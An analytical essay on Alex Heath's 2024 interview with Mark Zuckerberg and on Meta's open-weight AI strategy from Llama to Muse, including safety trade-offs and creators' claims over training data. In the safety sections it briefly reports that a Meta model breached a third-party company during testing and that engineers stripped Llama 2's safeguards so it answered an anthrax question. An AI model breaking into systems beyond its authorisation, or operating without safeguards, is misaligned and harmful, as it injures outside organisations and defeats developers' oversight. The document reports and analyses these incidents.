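# Alex Heath's September 2024 Decoder Interview with Mark Zuckerberg, and Zuckerberg's Case for Open-Source AI

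## What the interview was and what was said in it

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 25 September 2024 the technology news site The Verge published a long interview with him by Alex Heath, then its deputy editor, titled *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks AR glasses will replace your phone*. They talked first and longest about smart glasses, then about AI-generated posts, politics, Meta's reputation, teenagers, and the material Meta uses to train its AI. Zuckerberg is also one of the best-known executives to argue for giving AI models away, which he calls "open source" AI. He said little about it in this interview, but made the argument on other occasions before and after.

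### Heath, Decoder and Meta Connect

The audio came out the same day as an episode of Decoder, The Verge's interview podcast, under a different title, *Why Mark Zuckerberg wants to end the smartphone era* (2024). It runs an hour and eleven minutes, including an introduction and advertisements. Nilay Patel normally hosts Decoder, but he gave his place to Heath for Meta Connect, Meta's yearly developer conference. Patel called this "a tradition every fall". Heath had also guest-hosted *Mark Zuckerberg on Threads, the future of AI, and Quest 3* (2023), which came out on 27 September 2023 as that year's Connect opened.

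Heath knew the company well. He had joined The Verge in 2021, and a conference biography, HumanX's *Alex Heath*, credits him with breaking the news that Facebook would rename itself Meta. Just before the recording, he and Zuckerberg tried on Orion on camera. Orion is Meta's prototype of augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which show digital images as if they stood in the wearer's surroundings. Heath thought he was the first outsider to try them with Zuckerberg on camera. Patel remarked in the introduction that Zuckerberg was talkative "and you let him talk". This is a fair description, since Heath asks good short questions and seldom puts contrary evidence to his guest.

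Heath left The Verge in September 2025 to start a newsletter, Sources. On 10 September 2026, he announced in *Joining Sound Ventures* (Heath, 2026) that he was becoming a partner at a venture capital firm whose investments include OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to share. "I am hanging up my capital J journalist hat," he told Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital. He kept Sources, and had just published another conversation with Zuckerberg on its podcast. He was a staff journalist at the time of the 2024 interview, but was about to become an investor in the industry when he published the later one.

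### Llama, Meta AI and open-weight models

A language model is a program that produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer uses text, images and other material, called training data, to adjust the parameters until the output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model themselves instead of depending on someone else who has one.

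Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them, usually without seeing the training data. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's products or paid interface. A hospital could use an open-weight model to summarise patients' records on its own computers, without sending the records anywhere. With a closed model, it would have to send them to a service that the owner controls, on terms that the owner can change. The owner of a closed model can also cut off a customer who misuses it, which a company can no longer do once others have copies of the parameters. Zuckerberg calls open-weight models "open source", though stricter definitions of that term also require a free licence and information about the training data.

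Llama is Meta's family of open-weight language models, first released in February 2023. It powers Meta AI, the assistant that Meta builds into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its glasses. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta was both releasing the third generation, Llama 3, to developers and using it to run Meta AI.

Meta's work on Llama had gone well by the time of the interview. The company released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and Fortune (2024) judged that the models had mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy. Llama 3.2 followed at Connect and included Meta's first major models to take in images as well as text, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. Meta (2024) said it had made them by adding roughly 3 billion and 20 billion newly trained parameters to existing text models of 8 billion and 70 billion. Llama 3.2 also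 included two much smaller models, of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, for phones and eventually glasses. Meta also said that more than 400 million people used its assistant each month, 185 million of them each week.

### From glasses to politics

The first twenty-five minutes of the recording published by The Verge are about glasses. Zuckerberg explained that Meta would not sell its Orion glasses because they were still too expensive to make, and predicted that people would gradually do more with glasses and leave their phones in their pockets. Much of this part concerns the simpler Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which were already on sale and have a camera, a microphone and Meta AI but no display. When Heath asked how many Meta had sold, Zuckerberg answered that he did not know "if we've given a number on that". "I know. That's why I'm asking," said Heath. Zuckerberg gave no figure, but explained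 that Meta had to choose how many production lines to build before it knew the demand, and had guessed far too low. Heath was sympathetic to the larger prediction. He called phones "kind of boring and stale", and described walking round his back yard with the glasses and finding it obvious where the technology was going.

He was more doubtful about the next subject, pictures generated by Meta AI, which they discussed for ten minutes. Meta had begun testing these in people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, with some chosen to suit the user's interests and others showing the user. Heath called this one of the "wilder things" Meta's staff had told him about and asked how much of a feed such material would eventually fill.

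Zuckerberg replied that social media gains a new format every three to five years: written statuses, then links, photos, videos, the short-lived posts called stories, and short videos. He said most of the next ones would probably involve AI. He expected people to use it to make better things of their own, as he and his daughter had when they used Meta AI to illustrate a book she was writing. Businesses and creators would have AI characters to answer customers and fans, and these characters would have profiles, publish posts and perhaps comment on other people's. Meta had already announced AI assistants made in partnership with Snoop Dogg, Kendall Jenner and other celebrities at Connect a year earlier (Oreskovic, 2023). Zuckerberg also expected Meta AI to generate posts itself. Feeds had started with posts from friends, then added creators the user followed, then strangers picked by an algorithm,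 and he called AI-generated posts "the next logical jump". He would not guess how large a share of the feed they would take.

"I'm still wrestling with why people want this," Heath said. Zuckerberg replied that "the big change already happened" when feeds filled with posts from people users didn't follow. He said friends now talk in private messages and groups, and use the feed to find things to send each other. He admitted that Meta had been slow to compete with TikTok because it still thought of the feed as the place where people interact. This is a reasonable account of how feeds changed, but it doesn't answer Heath's question. A stranger's funny video is still made by a person, and Zuckerberg gave no evidence that users want posts that aren't.

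Heath then asked whether people who talk to AIs will talk less to one another. Zuckerberg cited a statistic that the average American has fewer than three close friends and supposed that people would like perhaps ten. He concluded, "My guess is no," and Heath moved on. The statistic, if right, shows that many people are short of company, but not whether an AI companion would lead them to spend more time with other people or replace the friends they have.

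Zuckerberg said Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X (formerly Twitter), was "on fire". He had always been interested in Twitter's structure, which puts a reply on the same level as the post it answers, so that a discussion can branch. He thought Twitter could have reached a billion people but had wasted the opportunity, and he wanted Threads to be "a kinder place" that did not begin with fights over news and politics. Heath countered that when something big happens, people want an app where everyone they follow is talking about it at once, and that with X apparently collapsing, nobody was providing one. Zuckerberg answered that other companies could, and that a service built for breaking news might lose more users by being unfriendly than it gained. He said Meta did not block political posts and showed them to people who followed the author, but did not go out of its way to recommend them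 to anyone else.

Heath asked whether that was itself a political decision, given that Zuckerberg was also keeping quiet about the presidential election six weeks away and making no donations. Zuckerberg said the main reason was that users had asked for less politics, though he granted that the company's own experience had shaped the policy. He wanted Meta to be "nonpartisan" and would not endorse a candidate, but added, "maybe I'm too naive, and maybe that's impossible". He was soon involved in politics again. *Zuckerberg Announces End of Fact-Checking Program*, a page in The Zuckerberg Files, an academic archive of his public statements, records that he announced on 7 January 2025 that Meta would stop fact-checking posts. American politicians had quarrelled over the practice for years. Three days later, he made a related appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast.

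### Old scandals, teenagers and the law

A week before the Decoder episode, the business podcast Acquired released *The Mark Zuckerberg Interview* (2024), in which Zuckerberg called his political miscalculation a 20-year mistake. When Heath brought this up, Zuckerberg explained that he meant the damage to Meta's reputation, then shortened the estimate, saying "Maybe it's 15." He said there had been real problems, but the company had also accepted blame for things it had not done, which had made it "a weak target".

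His example was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Zuckerberg said people believed the firm had taken all this data and used it in the campaign, and that when investigations found many of the first allegations "just completely wrong", the press reported this less prominently. Heath supplied part of the defence himself, saying "It turns out, it wasn't used". Zuckerberg then said he hates settling lawsuits because a company that settles invites more of them. Heath missed the chance to ask a harder question about Facebook's 2019 agreement to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, the agency's largest privacy penalty up to then, to settle an investigation set off by the Cambridge Analytica affair.

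Heath let a bigger claim about teenagers pass. Zuckerberg called youth mental health "the next big fight" and said that most of the high-quality research finds "no causal connection at a broad scale" between it and social media. Heath replied "Really?" but didn't ask for a study, and Zuckerberg named none. Zuckerberg had a serious point, since a causal link is hard to establish when unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. But a few minutes later he applied a looser standard of evidence to his rivals Apple and Google, whose software sends phone notifications. He said notifications seemed to him "a much greater contributor" to mental health problems than many particular apps, and he offered only his own impression as support.

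Zuckerberg also wanted Apple and Google to take over checking users' ages. He argued that phones already do something similar whenever a child makes a payment, and that the two companies could extend this into a control that lets parents decide which apps their children may use. Heath agreed ("It's hard for me to not see the logic in it, either") and suggested that Congress might have to settle who is responsible. Neither of them mentioned that a law giving Apple and Google the responsibility would relieve Meta and other companies of it. Zuckerberg described Meta's own role as giving parents tools, since families differ in how much technology they want for their children. He said his own parents had let him have plenty, and "I think it worked pretty well."

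Two shorter exchanges followed, on regulation and data. Zuckerberg complained that he had expected to deal with one regulator over Meta's use of data, but that regulators all over Europe now question the company about it. Heath then raised the grievance of people whose work goes into AI models without payment, and asked twice about compensation. When Zuckerberg said that individual creators and publishers tend to overestimate what their content is worth to a model, Heath replied, "Yeah, that's fair."

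Heath closed by asking what responsibility comes with augmenting reality for millions of people. Zuckerberg imagined a world "60 percent physical, 40 percent digital" and wondered whether a country's laws would govern the digital objects that people see within its borders. He said that Meta would not be right about everything and that different countries would settle these questions differently.

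### Where Llama came up

Llama comes up by name three times in the interview. Zuckerberg mentioned that the Ray-Ban glasses now ran on Llama 3.2. Heath observed that new Llama models were not available in Europe, and later, while asking about creators, said in passing, "I know you're giving away Llama." He did not ask why Meta gives it away, and Zuckerberg did not volunteer a reason. Zuckerberg came closest when he contrasted Meta's plan for many AI characters with the single assistant he saw Google and OpenAI building. That difference between products does not explain why Meta gives Llama away, since a company could run millions of characters on a closed model.

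Catastrophic risk from AI did not come up either. Researchers use the term for harm on the scale of an engineered epidemic, or of AI systems that people can no longer control. Heath raised the familiar harms of social media: loneliness, anger, distress among young people, and the use of people's data without their consent. Yet Meta made the case for open models that same day in its summary of Connect. "We believe open source AI is the right path forward," it wrote, calling such AI cheaper, easier to customise and more trustworthy than the alternative.

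Zuckerberg had already argued for open models in his September 2023 Decoder interview with Heath. The two discussed open and closed models again in April 2024, when Heath interviewed him about Llama 3 for The Verge. The conversation with Dwarkesh Patel accompanied the same release. Zuckerberg made his fullest statement in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", which The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) set out for general readers within days. He returned to the theme in August 2026 in what ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) called a manifesto. The following month, he argued to Heath that wide access to powerful AI is itself a form of safety, in a conversation that 虎嗅网's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026) reported in Chinese.

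## Zuckerberg's case for open models, his view of closed rivals and his answer on safety

In September 2023, Heath asked Zuckerberg why Meta, with its money, researchers and billions of users, had not kept its new Llama 2 model to itself. AIPressRoom's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg on Threads, the future of AI, and Quest 3* reproduces the transcript of that Decoder interview, which already contains most of what he has since argued about open models. Zuckerberg said that he was not a zealot, that Meta kept many of its systems closed, and that he leaned only "a little more pro-open source" than the other big companies.

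### What Meta gains by giving models away

Zuckerberg began his argument by saying that Meta has no cloud business, "so giving it away is fine." Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and charge for the software that runs on it, but Meta has no such customers to lose through a free release.

Zuckerberg thought that releasing its work openly also benefited Meta, and he gave two precedents. Meta published its server designs through the Open Compute project. Amazon and others ordered the same designs, so factories made more of them and the price fell for everyone, including Meta. Meta also created PyTorch, software for building AI models, and gave it away. It became the industry standard, so outsiders now write additions that Meta's engineers can use.

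PyTorch is a better precedent for Llama than the server example. When an outside programmer finds a way to run Llama faster, Meta can run its own assistant faster too. Large orders lower the cost of building each server, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing, however many people want it.

Zuckerberg admitted some of his staff had argued that preparing Llama 2 for the public would distract Meta from its real job of making consumer products. He said the company got over this objection fairly quickly. The dispute over safety lasted longer. He said nobody wanted to keep the model closed mainly to hold on to a competitive advantage.

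Zuckerberg did not mention that open models also help Meta by putting its competitors under financial pressure, an effect Time reported in 2024. A company that depends on selling access to a model cannot charge much for it when another company gives a similar one away. Meta therefore had a reason to favor open models even if no outsider ever improved one, though its rivals' customers also gained from the lower prices.

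In his open letter of July 2024, Zuckerberg also complained about Apple, whose rules for iPhone apps had taught him not to depend on a competitor's platform. (He gave The Verge a similar reason for building glasses two months later.) He also wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from accumulating too much power (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

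### His suspicion of rivals

In September 2023 Zuckerberg said that companies selling access to closed models "talk their book" when they warn about the dangers of open ones, as investors do when they recommend what they already own. He had heard of such companies privately lobbying against open source, and he worried this would lead to rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. In January 2024 he told Heath that the companies with the biggest leads were often the ones calling for restrictions on how everyone else builds AI, and that this fitted their strategy remarkably well.

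Zuckerberg conceded both times that many of these people were sincere. Their financial interest is a fair reason to examine their evidence closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Meta had a financial interest in openness, so its arguments need the same scrutiny.

Zuckerberg also disagreed with his rivals about what they were building. In 2023 he said that OpenAI and Google seemed to expect "one big superintelligence, and they want to be it". A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human. He thought people would prefer many AIs, since nobody goes to one person or one app for everything. He gave the example of a small business that wants an AI to handle sales and support. Its owner needs to be sure that the AI will never recommend a competitor's products, so the competitor must have a different one. If every shop had its own, there would be 100 million AIs "just helping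 businesses sell things", plus those that creators would use to talk to their fans. By September 2024 he was speaking of hundreds of millions of AIs for businesses and creators.

The shop example shows that businesses will want AIs that are loyal to them, but it is weaker evidence against concentrated power, because loyalty can come from instructions given to a shared model. The assistant and celebrity characters that Meta launched in 2023 were all based on Llama 2. If a hundred million shop assistants also ran on one model, the company that controlled it would have power over all of them, and a flaw in the model would affect every shop. Open weights would help, since a shop could keep its own copy that nobody else could change or take away, but Zuckerberg didn't make that connection in the interview.

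### More eyes and faster repairs

Zuckerberg based his safety argument on ordinary software. He said open-source programs tend to be more secure because more people look for mistakes in them, and when someone finds one, everybody gets the fix. He feared that someone might learn to exploit a closed superintelligence, harming everyone who relies on it at once. With an open system, he said, people would find the problem and fix it, "just like your Mac or whatever gets patched".

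The Mac is an odd example, since Apple keeps most of its software closed. Apple can fix millions of Macs quickly because it controls the updates. The owner of a closed model can likewise correct or withdraw it for every user in an afternoon. Meta can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but it cannot make people install it or delete their old copies. Careful users will update, but anyone who wants the old version for a bad purpose will keep it.

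Mistakes are also harder to find. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading a program's source code, but nobody can tell from reading a model's parameters that it will give dangerous advice. Open weights are still valuable to outsiders, though they help more with discovering flaws than with repairing them. Researchers can measure what happens inside the model as it works, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat one another's experiments on an identical copy. They can do little of this with a closed model that they reach only through a paid interface, and its owner may alter it halfway through their study.

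### Incremental risk over a web search

At a meeting on AI with US senators that month, someone said that engineers had removed Llama 2's safeguards in a few days and that the model had then answered a question about making anthrax. "On its face, that sounds really bad," Zuckerberg told Heath, but he said that a Google search would bring up the same information on the first page of results in five seconds. He thought the model should be judged by how much "actual incremental risk" it created, meaning the harm it made possible beyond what people could already do.

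This is the right thing to measure. If a library book contains the same instructions, banning the model protects nobody. Llama 2 was a weak model by present standards, and he was probably right that it added little. But he would be wrong to treat the answer as settled for later models, because models improve while web search stays roughly the same. A search engine finds pages that people have written, while a capable model can explain a page to a reader who doesn't understand it, work out why an attempt failed, suggest what to try next and, as an agent, carry out some of the steps itself.

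Meta supplied an example three years later. On 5 August 2026, it disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. It was the third case in a few weeks of an AI model improperly getting into an outside company. Meta said in a statement that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that the news broke a day after Meta launched Muse Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already admitted to similar incidents, so the problem was not specific to a company that favours open models. But Google was no longer a sensible baseline,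 at least for hacking, because a web search cannot break into a company.

Zuckerberg's second argument drew on Meta's fight against networks of fake accounts. Meta can't stop Russia from trying to build them, he said, but it can make the work so difficult that Russia turns to something else. In the same way, safeguards that take engineers several days to dismantle would make a model less attractive than a search engine. The comparison fails because Meta keeps monitoring its social networks and can remove fake accounts whenever they appear. With an open-weight model, one skilled group can remove the safeguards once and post the altered copy for others to download, so the safeguards do little to hinder later attackers.

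Choosing the baseline is also difficult. If other developers have already released open models of equal strength, one more adds little risk, and a company can use this to justify releasing nearly any model that is slightly behind the best. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk may add up to a large one, and nobody can take back a release that turns out to have been a mistake.

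The best reply to all this is that defenders get the same tools. A hospital or a city government can use an open model to find weaknesses in its own software before an attacker does, without asking a supplier's permission. In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions will keep their advantage over criminals because they have far more computing power. This is plausible for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it the same week, but much less plausible for biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months even when AI helps design it. Owners of closed models can also give defenders early access while watching for misuse, although the defenders then depend on the owner's goodwill.

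### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg never promised to open everything. In 2023 he said Meta would test the next Llama for risks before deciding how to release it. But his emphasis changed in July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta was rebuilding its AI work in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

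The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was closed, so for a few months Meta treated its newest model as OpenAI and Google treated theirs. People could use it free in Meta's apps, and selected partners got a preview of an API. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model ranked fourth on an index of leading models and that Meta had not disclosed its parameter count, design or training data.

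On 10 August, five days after the disclosure about the hacking, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone". He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" (quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*) and that restricting open models would be a mistake. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. Hugging Face (2026) explained that Meta had distilled it from a larger Muse model, meaning that Meta trained it on the larger model's output. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

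The essay's case for openness was mainly about power. Zuckerberg wrote that it seemed "inherently problematic" to think that safety required "an extreme concentration of power". The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) read this as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so institutions will gain at the expense of individuals if those labs lead. He also defended distillation by outsiders. The Trump administration had vowed to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, but Zuckerberg wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This principle is awkward for any company that sells access to a strong model, since a customer can use the model's answers to train a cheaper competitor.

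Zuckerberg's critics also disagreed with one another. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Aguirre cited the recent hacking incidents and asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far faster and more capable. He wanted governments to pause the development of advanced AI. He was objecting to building a superintelligence at all, whoever holds the weights. Zuckerberg overlooked the option of not building one, writing as if the only choices were wide distribution and rule by a few.

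Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best ..." but thought he was right about open models. Lane believed that people need them to protect things like voting systems from AI that can hack. He worried, though, that everyone would come to rely on Meta's models and that Meta would be the only winner. Free models would spread power better if they came from many sources rather than one, and Lane's objection is hard to answer using Zuckerberg's own argument about concentration.

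Others examined Zuckerberg's motives. 404 Media, a technology news site, wrote that he publishes such essays to serve his company and meant this one to answer the backlash against AI and against Meta's own practices. The software consultant Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and no mention of advertising. That omission matters more than the other criticisms because Meta gets most of its revenue from advertisers, so it is not simply on the side of individuals against institutions.

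### Muse Spark Open and the models that Meta sells

Meta kept its promise on 15 October, about nine weeks after the essay, by releasing Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open-weight form of Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them, about 5 percent, for each fragment of text it produces. This greatly reduces calculation, but a computer must still hold the whole model in memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two of Apple's most powerful desktop machines, with a combined terabyte of memory. Anyone who can afford the machines can now work with the model in private.

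The word "US" in Meta's title matters because Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. When the French company Mistral released its own trillion-parameter model that autumn, Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, described it as a challenge to "Chinese dominance" of the field. China's lead weakens one fear about Muse Spark Open, since a criminal who wanted a strong open model already had others. It also makes Meta's release less important as a check on concentrated power.

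Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said the model met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. The full evaluation report was to follow "soon". That delay would be minor for a closed model, but here it meant outsiders could read the complete evidence only after the release had become irreversible. Meta also pointed developers to tools for training the model further, which they need to adapt it to their own work. Further training can also weaken the safeguards Meta added.

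The licence is narrower than Muse Glimmer's. Meta says its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. Kitson suggests that the release suits European law, which exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. A model with restricted commercial use probably would not qualify.

Three days before this release, Meta had launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, available through a paid programming interface and to Muse Code subscribers. *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿*, by the Chinese outlet TMTPost, reported that prices start at 20 US cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and that Muse Wonder Full costs up to $200 a month. TMTPost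 concluded that open models were no longer Meta's priority.

This undoes much of the argument from 2023, when Meta could give models away because it sold nothing that a free model would undercut. Meta now sells access to Muse Spark 1.2, and even the model it opened, Muse Spark Open, competes with that service. Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers, lists a much cheaper version of 1.2 for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open at home gives Meta neither money nor data. Meta deserves some credit for releasing it anyway, since this release, unlike Llama's, came at a cost to the company. But Meta limited the loss by opening a model that it had already surpassed.

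Zuckerberg suggested on Heath's podcast in September that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, and Kitson contrasts that remark with the closing of Muse Wonder. Whether the two conflict depends on what Zuckerberg meant. If he meant models that a lab keeps entirely for its own use, selling access to Muse Wonder is consistent with his view. But he can no longer easily claim that everyone should be able to inspect a company's most powerful model.

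Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Three years earlier, Zuckerberg had warned that companies selling access to closed models were "talking their book" when they gave such reasons. That warning now applies to Meta. Its reasons may still be good, but if so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's may have been too.

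## His claim that creators overestimate the value of their content

Meta trains its models, open or closed, on material that other people made. Near the end of the September 2024 interview, Heath called it "a naturally bad feeling" to have one's data used in a new way without control or payment, and asked whether Zuckerberg sympathised.

Zuckerberg said that each new medium raises questions about how far people still control what they have published and about fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He said these questions would need to be "relitigated and rediscussed in the AI era" so that companies could build what society wants them to build. When Heath asked what a clear answer would look like, Zuckerberg said only that it should start with a framework for the process.

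Heath asked whether Meta might pay creators directly. Zuckerberg thought many arrangements were possible, but said "individual creators or publishers tend to overestimate the value of their specific content". He compared them with news publishers, who constantly ask Meta for money while its users ask for less news. When a publisher tells Meta to pay or take its content down, Meta takes it down. He called such disputes negotiations, and said "once people walk, you figure out where the value really is". He expected the same to happen with AI. Meta would form "certain partnerships" for important material, and if other people demanded that it leave their work out, "then we just wouldn't use their content". He didn't think leaving it out would change the outcome much.

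In *Mark Zuckerberg*, The Verge's own news story on the interview, Robertson paraphrased Zuckerberg as saying that most creators' individual work "isn't valuable enough for it to matter", and warned creators not to expect payment. In *Zuckerberg Says It's Fine to Train AI on Your Data*, Tangermann called the comments tone deaf. Zuckerberg had said that people overestimate the value of their work, which is milder than saying it has none.

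Zuckerberg made three separate claims: that one creator's work adds almost nothing to a model, that walking away from a negotiation shows what content is worth, and that Meta leaves out the work of people who refuse. The first claim is mostly true, but it barely supports the other two. It also doesn't address Heath's point about control, since people can reasonably object to a company using their family photographs even if the photographs are worthless to the company.

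### One contribution and a million

The marginal value of someone's data is how much worse a model would be if its developer left only that data out of training. It is usually tiny because the remaining data includes similar material. A model trained without one recipe for onion soup can learn from thousands of others.

A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose a model's error is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.1. The exponent is only illustrative, but error does tend to fall in roughly this way, with each new batch of data helping less than the one before. If every piece of data is equally useful, removing some of it has these effects:

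| Share of the data removed | Rise in the model's error |
|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.00001% |
| One hundredth | 0.1% |
| Half | 7% |
| Nine tenths | 26% |

Suppose a million people each contributed one millionth of the data. The harms from removing each person alone add up to 10 percent. But removing nine tenths of them together causes 26 percent harm, and removing everyone leaves no model. If a developer paid each person only for the harm their own departure would cause, it would pay far less than the whole collection is worth to it.

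Nick Vincent, a computer scientist who studies bargaining over data, responded to Zuckerberg's claim within days of the interview in Data Leverage's *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work*. He agreed that the average creator's influence on a model is nearly zero and that a fair payment tomorrow would probably be small. But he thought Zuckerberg had assumed that creators could never organise. Workers' wages depend partly on whether they can bargain together, and Vincent expected the same of payments for data. He thought organising might be easier online, where someone could join a bargaining group with a click.

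The table also shows that this would be hard. Even an enormous union that controlled one percent of the data could raise the error by only 0.1 percent if it left. A smaller group would need data containing something that the rest lacks.

Books may qualify as valuable training content. In July 2023, authors including Sarah Silverman sued Meta for training Llama on their books (*Kadrey v. Meta*). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the fullest account of the evidence. One of Meta's own experts explained that books are useful because they are "long but consistent", which helps a model learn to work with long passages. A Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

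Another expert for Meta said that a single book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, which was "no different from noise". The figure is better read as the limit of what the test could detect than as an average book's contribution, since at that rate a hundred books would add about 6 percent, and Meta had millions. Vincent noted in April 2025 that such results also depend on the size of the model, the length of training and the choice of test. He mainly objected that no technical method can decide whether to measure one book or a whole group, because that depends on which authors can act together. He therefore wanted developers to publish values for firms and whole sectors.

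Meta had tested books in bulk by training Llama with and without them. According to a Business Insider article that newscontroller (2025) reposted, adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's score on a test of yes-or-no questions by 4.5 percent, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6 percent. The larger set oddly helped less, so these figures are probably noisy too. Still, the gain from fiction was at least a hundred times the largest effect that Meta's expert said a single book could have.

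Seven months before the interview, Zuckerberg had praised the value of data in bulk. Sternlicht (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg explained how Meta will crush Google and Microsoft at AI*, quoted him telling investors that Meta's services held "hundreds of billions of publicly shared images" and tens of billions of public videos. He estimated that this was more than Common Crawl, the collection of web pages that supplied about two thirds of the training data for the first two Llamas. He described the whole collection as an advantage over Google and Microsoft, even though no single image or video in it matters much to Meta.

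### When Meta walked away from news

Events in Canada tested Zuckerberg's idea about bargaining. A law passed in 2023 required large platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Instead, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there that August. Similarweb, an internet traffic measurement company, found that Canadians' use of Facebook stayed roughly the same in the first weeks of the block. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost about 85 percent of their engagement on the two services.

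The block is good evidence for Zuckerberg. It removed every publisher at once, so it measured their collective value to Facebook, which was apparently small. The publishers needed Facebook's audience much more than Facebook needed their links. But the block measured only the value of news to Meta's business. Zuckerberg had just said that Meta showed more news than its users wanted because news was socially important, and a count of Facebook's users would not show the social loss from removing it.

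The Australian case was less clear. Meta blocked news there in February 2021, restored it about a week later when the government agreed to amend its law, and then paid some publishers for about three years. Both sides had something to lose, and the result depended on politics as well as on the value of the news.

We can't learn much about training data from either case. Meta lost the links when it blocked Canadian news, but a company that already has a copy of a book can end talks with the author and keep using the book. Any price they negotiate then reflects what the company will pay to avoid a lawsuit, which may be very different from what the book is worth to it.

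Zuckerberg was right that Meta would make some deals. A month after the interview it signed one with Reuters for news in Meta AI's answers, and in December 2025 it announced agreements with publishers including CNN, Fox News, USA Today, People Inc. and Le Monde. These agreements let Meta AI answer questions about current events and link to the publishers' articles. Meta has a clear reason to pay for today's news, which it can't get from an old archive, so news publishers are in a much stronger position than a novelist whose books are already in the archive.

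### How Meta got its books

Meta initially tried to buy licences. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, and the company approached several major publishers. Some never replied, and only one proposed a price. The right to license books for AI training usually belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and no organisation could license those rights for all of them.

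In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books free whether or not they are under copyright. It planned to test whether the books improved Llama and, if they did, to license those or similar works. In spring 2023, after licensing talks had failed and staff had escalated the question to Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It then compared LibGen with the catalogues of certain publishers it had been negotiating with, found that LibGen had most of their available books, and gave up on licensing.

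Meta staff had other reasons to stop pursuing licences. The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) quoted internal messages in which staff called one possible deal "unreasonably expensive" and complained that publishers took more than four weeks to deliver data. A director of engineering warned that after licensing even one book, Meta would no longer be able to "lean into fair use strategy". If Meta followed that reasoning, its refusal to pay for a book does not show that the book had little value, because even a cheap licence could have weakened its legal defence for all the others.

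Meta (2025) later argued in court that no market for licensing the authors' books existed or was likely to form. The difficulties with rights were real, but Meta was one of the few possible customers, and it had stopped trying to buy licenses once it had the books for free.

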